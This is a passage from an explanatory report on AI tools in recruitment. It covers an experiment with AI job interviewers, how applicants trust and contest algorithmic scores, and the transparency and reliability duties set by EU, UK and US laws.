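| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
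| Received a job offer | 8.7% | 9.7% |
| Accepted the offer, if they got one | 93.6% | 92.1% |
| Likelihood of recommending the company (1–10) | 8.84 | 8.97 |
| Felt discriminated against because of gender | 6.0% | 3.3% |

Of the four gaps, only those in job offers and reported discrimination were statistically significant. The 12% rise in offers reported earlier amounts to about one extra offer for every 100 applicants. The newest version of the paper, revised in September 2026, adds that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive, which makes it less likely that the interviews merely helped weaker candidates look good.

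Few of the company's recruiters expected this. In a survey of 173 of them after the experiment, 15% predicted that AI interviews would lead to more offers, 13% predicted that they would improve retention, and 61% expected lower-quality interviews.

However, about 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and those who finished found the conversation less natural than applicants interviewed by a person did. The last two rows of the table come from a survey that only 14% of invited applicants completed. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended, though the company had no role in the analysis.

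### Why real choices look more favourable than survey answers

The applicants in the Philippines seem far happier with AI than the people in most experiments, but the two groups were mostly reacting to different uses of it. Lavanchy and colleagues asked about algorithms that made the hiring decision, while the Filipino applicants were choosing who would ask the questions and knew that a person would decide. Many of them might have chosen differently if the AI had also been deciding whom to hire, since human involvement in the decision mattered so much to the job seekers Wang and colleagues surveyed.

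The AI interviewer was also more convenient because applicants could talk to it at any time, even straight after being invited, whereas they had to wait for a recruiter to find a free slot. Hypothetical questions usually don't mention this wait. They also encourage people to compare AI with an ideal recruiter, while real applicants may remember recruiters who were rushed or prejudiced.

The procedure may also have nudged people towards the AI. When applicants didn't choose in time, the voice agent phoned them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. That can't explain the whole result, because 69% of applicants still chose the AI at the recruitment offices, where human recruiters asked them.

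General attitudes to AI poorly predicted whether people chose an AI interviewer. Among survey respondents who had been given a choice, 77% of those who expected AI to affect them positively at work chose the AI interviewer, but so did 65% of those who expected it to harm them. People who need a job may also put up with a process they disapprove of. The job seekers surveyed by Wang and colleagues rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI at 3.24 out of 5 on average, but the legitimacy of AI hiring at only 2.85. A steady flow of applications therefore doesn't show that applicants trust the tool.

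#### When applicants walk away

Other applicants have been less willing to talk to an AI. At micro1, the recruitment platform described earlier, only a quarter of those invited completed the AI interview. The interview was an extra task for them, whereas the applicants in the Philippines would have been interviewed anyway. The low figure therefore can't be attributed to distrust of AI alone.

Some applicants may trust AI more than they trust people. In a field experiment, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found that women were more likely to complete an application when AI rather than people would assess it. Survey answers suggested that women expected human assessors to be biased.

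#### What a choice gives away

Letting applicants choose between an AI and a human interviewer seems respectful, but their choice can also reveal something about their abilities. In the Philippines, applicants who chose the AI later averaged 3.14 out of 6 on a language test, compared with 3.37 for those who chose a human, and did slightly worse on an analytical test.

Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Reshidi built using data from the experiment. In the model, applicants gain from choosing their interviewer if the employer ignores the choice. If the employer treats the choice as a sign of ability, it hires more accurately, but weaker applicants end up worse off than if it had assigned interviewers at random, even when everyone knows that the choice counts. An employer that lets applicants choose should therefore tell them whether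 their choice will affect the hiring decision.

### Explanations that agree with the applicant

Applicants often want to know why a tool gave them their score. In *Let's Get You Hired*, Bhattacharya and Verbert (2025) built a chatbot to explain this and tested it with 20 job seekers. Each person uploaded a CV and a job advert. The system gave them a match score with reasons, then answered questions about their chances and how to improve them. One language model played a critical recruiter, another played an encouraging mentor, and a third combined their advice.

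Participants rated the system 30% higher on trust and 40% higher on fairness than the conventional hiring processes they had been through. In interviews, 18 of the 20 linked their trust to the system's explanations of how their profile matched the job. Its assessment often agreed with their own. One said that some of the suggestions were "spot-on, as I am aware of these flaws".

The comparison favours the chatbot, which gave advice and never rejected anyone. Participants compared it with their memories of real applications, some of which had presumably failed without explanation. The study shows that job seekers value specific feedback, but not that they would trust the same system if an employer used it to turn them down.

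An applicant's agreement with a tool's assessment is weak evidence that the tool is reliable. Suppose a tool is right about whether 70% of applicants meet a job's requirements, applicants are right about themselves 60% of the time, and the two make mistakes independently. When they agree, the tool is right only about 78% of the time, compared with 70% overall. The real improvement is probably smaller, because the tool works from a CV the applicant wrote and may repeat the applicant's misjudgements.

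An applicant who trusts a tool only when it agrees with them will ignore its most useful advice, such as a warning that they lack a qualification they hadn't thought important. Bhattacharya and Verbert's participants seemed more careful. Several said they would check what the system told them, and one would do so even if it predicted a 100% chance of getting the job.

They were also forgiving when the system forgot details it had already read in the CV. Most participants said they didn't expect AI to be right every time, and several said they would correct it when it misinterpreted something. They could be patient because the conversation continued and nothing depended on the score. If an employer's tool forgets a skill, the applicant may be rejected and never learn why.

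### When is reassurance honest?

A reassurance informs applicants only if an employer with a worse process couldn't truthfully offer it too. Many common ones fail this test.

| Reassurance | How it could be true but misleading | What would inform applicants |
|---|---|---|
| "Our AI is approved" | Somebody checked its data security | Who tested the scores, for which jobs, and how many suitable people the tool missed |
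| "A human makes the final decision" | The human sees only people the tool has passed | Whether a person reads applications before rejecting them |
| "Our AI hires more women than recruiters do" | This holds across all jobs but not for this one | Separate figures for this kind of job |
| "You can choose a human interviewer" | The choice counts against some applicants | Whether the people making the decision see the choice |

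The promise of human review needs the most care because applicants value it so much. But the job seekers surveyed by Wang and colleagues hardly distinguished between a human who decides after AI suggestions and one who decides after AI screening. They preferred the first by only three percentage points, even though applicants whom the software screens out in the second arrangement get no human decision.

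PSG's promise was more substantial, because a recruiter reviewed the interview and the applicant's test results before deciding. The manager in the ICO's case study, who glanced at the red-rated applications before rejecting them, could have made a similar-sounding promise. An employer could show the difference by publishing how often its reviewers reverse a rejection, although a low rate could mean either that the tool is good or that the reviewers aren't paying attention. Results from planted test cases would be more informative.

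Honest information will sometimes lower trust, and that can help the applicant. Someone with a foreign diploma who learns that a tool overlooks some foreign qualifications can explain the diploma in the application or ask for a human evaluation. A general assurance that the tool is fair would give them no reason to do either.

### What an applicant needs to contest a score

A score on its own gives an applicant nothing to dispute. In the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, the software overlooked a "Magister" degree. An applicant in that position couldn't find the mistake from a score of 48%, but if they learned that the software had found no degree, they could correct the error in one sentence.

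Applicants can contest a result only if they know that they were rejected and that a tool contributed to the decision. They also need to see the facts the software took from their CV and the requirements it marked as unmet. The law gives some applicants a right to part of this information. Factual errors are the easiest to prove. A low rating for "adaptability" based on an online game is much harder to challenge, because the applicant has no record that could disprove it.

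The applicant also needs someone with the authority to change the result while the job is still open. That person should read the application before looking at the score. Running the corrected CV through the tool again isn't enough if the tool gives inconsistent scores.

Detailed explanations make a tool easier to game. If applicants learn that it rewards the phrase "stakeholder management", many will add it to their applications. Employers can limit this by telling applicants which advertised requirement they seemed not to meet, without publishing the weight of every keyword. They can also ask for evidence of anything applicants add.

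Even a good appeals process can't reveal every kind of unfairness. An applicant can't tell from one rejection whether the tool rejects people of their ethnic group more often than others. Checking for this requires access to many applicants' results. The bias audit, which job seekers valued least, is meant to do that.

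## What reliability information does the law require?

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023. An audit can show that a tool selects men and women at similar rates without showing that it picks good workers. Other laws require vendors to write instructions for employers, require employers to train the staff who oversee a tool, or require both vendors and employers to explain rejections. The most detailed rules, in the EU's AI Act, don't yet apply to recruitment.

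### What vendors must tell employers

The AI Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates among its "high-risk" uses. *Article 13* (European Commission) requires the vendor of a high-risk tool to give employers instructions that state its intended purpose, its expected accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. "When appropriate", the instructions must also state how well the tool performs for specific groups.

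The AI Act sets no minimum accuracy. Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level, and *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the European think tank CERRE, treats how to apply both articles as an open question. A vendor could therefore report only how often its tool agrees with past hiring decisions. Article 15 also requires consistent performance throughout a tool's life, but neither article explicitly requires vendors to check whether the same applicant gets the same score twice.

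#### When the EU rules start

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment tools, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new date is fixed regardless of when the standards appear, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

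A tool on the market before that date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers later sales of the same model. An employer could therefore buy an old tool in 2029 and receive no accuracy figure. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A vendor that updates its tool as often as Talenteria could lose the exemption quickly, but the Regulation's recital on this exemption gives no examples of a significant change.

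Employers may also disagree about which tools are high-risk. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that the European Commission's draft guidelines include tools that materially influence a hiring decision, even if a person makes the final choice. An employer therefore couldn't escape the rules just by saying that its tool only supports decisions. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) gave CV screening, candidate ranking and interview evaluation as typical examples of high-risk tools, and still described the guidelines as a draft in November.

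#### Colorado's narrower list

Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, almost a year before the EU rules. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, vendors will have to describe a tool's intended uses, its known limitations and risks, the categories of data used to train it, and how to monitor it and review its output. The list doesn't include an accuracy figure. Vendors must also tell employers about material updates, which should help with figures that go out of date.

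A vendor's liability for discrimination is generally limited to uses it intended or marketed, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Overhauls Its AI Law*. This gives vendors a reason to define those uses narrowly. An employer that wants to score warehouse workers might then find that the vendor supports the tool only for sales jobs.

### What employers must give their recruiters

The instructions that the AI Act requires go to the employer, and a recruiter may never see them. However, *Article 26* (European Commission) requires employers to follow the instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires vendors to design a tool so that these people can understand its limitations, interpret and override its output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Both articles start to apply to recruitment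 tools in December 2027.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act focuses too much on vendors and doesn't adequately address the design and context that cause automation bias. For example, recruiters using the same tool might have an afternoon to review 40 applications at one company and 400 at another, and the vendor doesn't control that workload.

Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether a dashboard displays a warning, but not whether a recruiter had it in mind when rejecting someone. Awareness also may not improve decisions. Kupfer and colleagues tested an error warning and a responsibility notice, and neither led to detectably better choices.

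A general training duty has applied in the EU since February 2025, but the Omnibus weakened it. Employers must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, and need not guarantee a particular level of it. Legal 500's *AI In HR* still describes a stricter duty to ensure adequate understanding.

#### What counts as human involvement?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to hiring. Article 22 gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Employers can't avoid the article by having someone approve automated decisions without reviewing them. Guidelines from EU data protection regulators require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

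In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended this reasoning to scores. It ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that lenders relied on heavily. If courts apply the ruling to hiring, a vendor could be responsible for the decision when an employer rejects someone largely because of the vendor's score.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since relaxed the UK's version of Article 22. Employers can now make solely automated decisions in more circumstances, provided that applicants can learn about the decision, contest it and ask for human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so these rules would still apply to an employer who only glanced at each application before rejecting it.

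Colorado faces a similar question because its law covers only tools that "materially influence" a decision. In October 2026, the state's Department of Law published draft rules that presume such influence if the decision-maker reviewed the tool's output and the outcome was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would also apply when a reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as the tool.

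An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the reviewer independently considered substantial information. Recruiters who record a verdict before seeing the score would have that evidence, so the rule could encourage employers to adopt this practice.

Colorado's law may not cover AI tools that influence hiring decisions in subtler ways. It excludes tools used solely to "summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026). An employer might argue that this exclusion applies to AI summaries of interviews, even if managers never read the transcripts.

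### What employers must tell applicants

Most rules on telling applicants about AI require employers to disclose that they use a tool, but not how well it works. Since 2 August 2026, people in the EU have had a right to know when they are interacting with an AI system, such as an AI interviewer. From December 2027, employers must also tell applicants when a high-risk tool makes or assists a decision about them.

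Article 86 of the AI Act goes further by giving people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the tool's role in a decision that significantly harms them, and of the decision's main elements. *Article 86*, a page on the unofficial website artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the start date as 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus didn't postpone that part of the Act. But the right covers only high-risk tools, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that define them. The exemption for older tools also refers to the Act as a whole, so it may cover Article 86 too. Applicants rejected in December 2026 therefore can't count on getting an explanation under Article 86.

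The GDPR gives candidates firmer rights when a decision is solely automated. They can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, express their point of view, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

In the US, applicants' rights depend on where they live or apply. The main state and city rules require the following:

| Place | Start | What applicants receive |
|---|---|---|
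| Illinois | 2020 for AI analysis of video interviews, 2026 for AI in hiring generally | For video interviews, an explanation of how the AI works and what it evaluates, and a chance to refuse consent. Otherwise, notice that the employer uses AI. |
| New York City | 2023 | Notice at least ten business days before use, including which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. |
| California | January 2027, for businesses under the state's privacy law | Notice before use, information on request about how the tool reached its result, and in some cases a right to opt out. |
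| Colorado | January 2027 | Notice before use and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, an explanation of the tool's role and how to request more information and human review. |

California's rules apply to tools that replace or substantially replace human decisions. An employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess people's ability to do the job, the tool works for that purpose, and it doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The rules are unusual in making validity a legal condition, but applicants have no general right to see the evidence that a tool is valid.

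Colorado's draft rules would let applicants see their final score or rank. They could correct the facts behind it but not the score itself. For example, if the software missed an applicant's "Magister" degree, the applicant could insist that the employer record it, but not that the employer raise a score of 48 to 70.

A lawsuit against Eightfold, which sells software that ranks applicants, could give applicants broader rights. The jobseekers who sued in January 2026 argue that Eightfold's assessments are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law best known for regulating credit files. If courts accept this argument, applicants could see and dispute a report before an employer rejected them because of it. The law also requires companies that compile these reports to follow reasonable procedures to make them as accurate as possible.

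### What regulators and the public can see

#### New York City's bias audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to substantially assist or replace hiring decisions must have an independent auditor test the tool each year. The employer must publish a summary with the audit date, the data source, the number of applicants, and selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It must also publish impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate.

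For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead compares what share of each group scores above the median. If 55% of men and 44% of women score above it, the women's impact ratio is 0.44/0.55, or 0.80. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

The audits don't have to cover validity, accuracy or consistency, so software that picked applicants at random could get excellent audit results. An auditor may also combine data from several employers, so the published ratios can hide an adverse impact in one company's jobs, as they would have done at pymetrics.

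Few employers have published an audit. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tool influences decisions enough to need an audit.

#### Evidence of validity

US federal law requires evidence of validity mainly when a selection procedure has an adverse impact. The employer must then show that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, describe three ways to do this. An employer can show that scores correlate with job performance, that the test contains a representative sample of the work, or that it measures a trait the job requires.

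An employer whose tool has no adverse impact generally doesn't need this evidence. Employers that do have it normally give it to an investigator or court, and recruiters may never see it. Federal investigations became less likely after April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on adverse impact.

Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. Courts can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the test was, and what the employer did about the results. This gives employers a reason to test their tools, but the regulations don't require them to publish the results.

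Private lawsuits may reveal more evidence. In July 2024, a federal judge allowed a discrimination case against Workday, a large HR software company, to proceed on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The applicants alleged that employers had delegated the job of rejecting people to Workday's software. In May 2025, the judge let applicants aged 40 and over pursue an age discrimination claim together. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. But vendors that may be liable for rejections have more reason to keep evidence that their scores are valid, and litigation can force them to disclose it.

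Professional standards come closest to covering everything an employer should ask for. In 2023, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, a US professional body, recommended that AI-based assessments predict job performance accurately, give consistent scores when people are reassessed, treat groups fairly, and come with enough documentation for an auditor to check them. The recommendations are voluntary, but an employer can write them into a contract.

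#### Audits and registers in the UK and EU

In November 2024, the ICO reported on audits of companies that develop or supply AI recruitment software and made almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred applicants' gender or ethnicity from details such as their names, and the ICO considered these inferences too inaccurate for monitoring bias. It also warned that better-than-chance accuracy isn't enough to show that a tool treats people fairly.

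The ICO's report described problems across the companies it audited, so an employer couldn't use it to decide whether to buy a particular product. The EU's planned public database should be more useful for that. Vendors of high-risk recruitment tools will have to submit their instructions for use, and anyone will be able to read the accuracy figures in them.

Vendors that consider their tools exempt from the high-risk rules must also register them, but the Omnibus removed their duty to summarise their reasons in the database. Applicants and researchers therefore won't be able to read those reasons there. Vendors must still document their assessment, which national authorities can request.

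### How the duties compare with what a recruiter needs

A recruiter could use a tool that complies with all these laws and still not know when to follow its recommendations. The table compares the questions a recruiter might ask with the closest legal duty.

| Question | Closest legal duty | What can still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| How often are its recommendations right? | EU vendors must state accuracy and its metrics from December 2027 | A figure for this job and these applicants |
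| Would the same applicant get the same score again? | EU rules on robustness and consistent performance | A rescoring test |
| Do high scorers do better at work? | US employers may have to prove validity if there is an adverse impact | Evidence when there is no adverse impact |
| Does it select some groups less often? | New York City employers must publish impact ratios | Separate figures for each employer or job |
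| Which recommendations should I check? | Vendors must disclose known limitations in the EU and Colorado | A warning on the applications affected |
| Do I have time to check them? | EU employers must give overseers the "necessary support" | A limit on workload |

An employer could fill most of these gaps with a document like the specimen reliability statement given earlier, but would still have to give recruiters enough time to act on it.

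### Objections about cost and trade secrets

Businesses have already persuaded lawmakers to remove some duties. Colorado's original AI law, passed in 2024, would have required employers to assess the impact of high-risk tools and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act*, critics said the law was unworkable and would burden smaller companies disproportionately. In April 2026, the AI company X.AI sued to block the law, and the federal government asked to join the case. The state replaced the law in May, before it took effect.

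Crenshaw raises similar objections to the new draft rules, which would require employers to name every source of the personal data a tool uses, including sources further up a vendor's supply chain. An employer that didn't hold the relevant data itself would have 15 days to give an applicant a list of every third party that did. Crenshaw considers this infeasible for employers with many vendors and wants the state to require only categories of sources. He also points out that the state hasn't published an estimate of the cost of compliance, and asks for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear.

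The objection to tracing data is stronger than a general objection to testing. A small employer makes too few hires to validate a tool well. But a vendor can spread the cost of a large study over many clients, each of which can then check a sample of its own applications.

Crenshaw also objects to giving applicants their final scores, arguing that people could use them to work out how a model operates. He suggests disclosing the categories of personal data behind a score instead. That would protect vendors, but an applicant whose degree the software had missed would learn only that it had considered education.

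In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach a result, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

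Trade secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding a tool's test results than for withholding its weights. A rival that learned the weights could copy the tool, and applicants who learned them could tailor their CVs to it. Knowing that the tool misses 15 in every 100 suitable applicants would not help either of them much.
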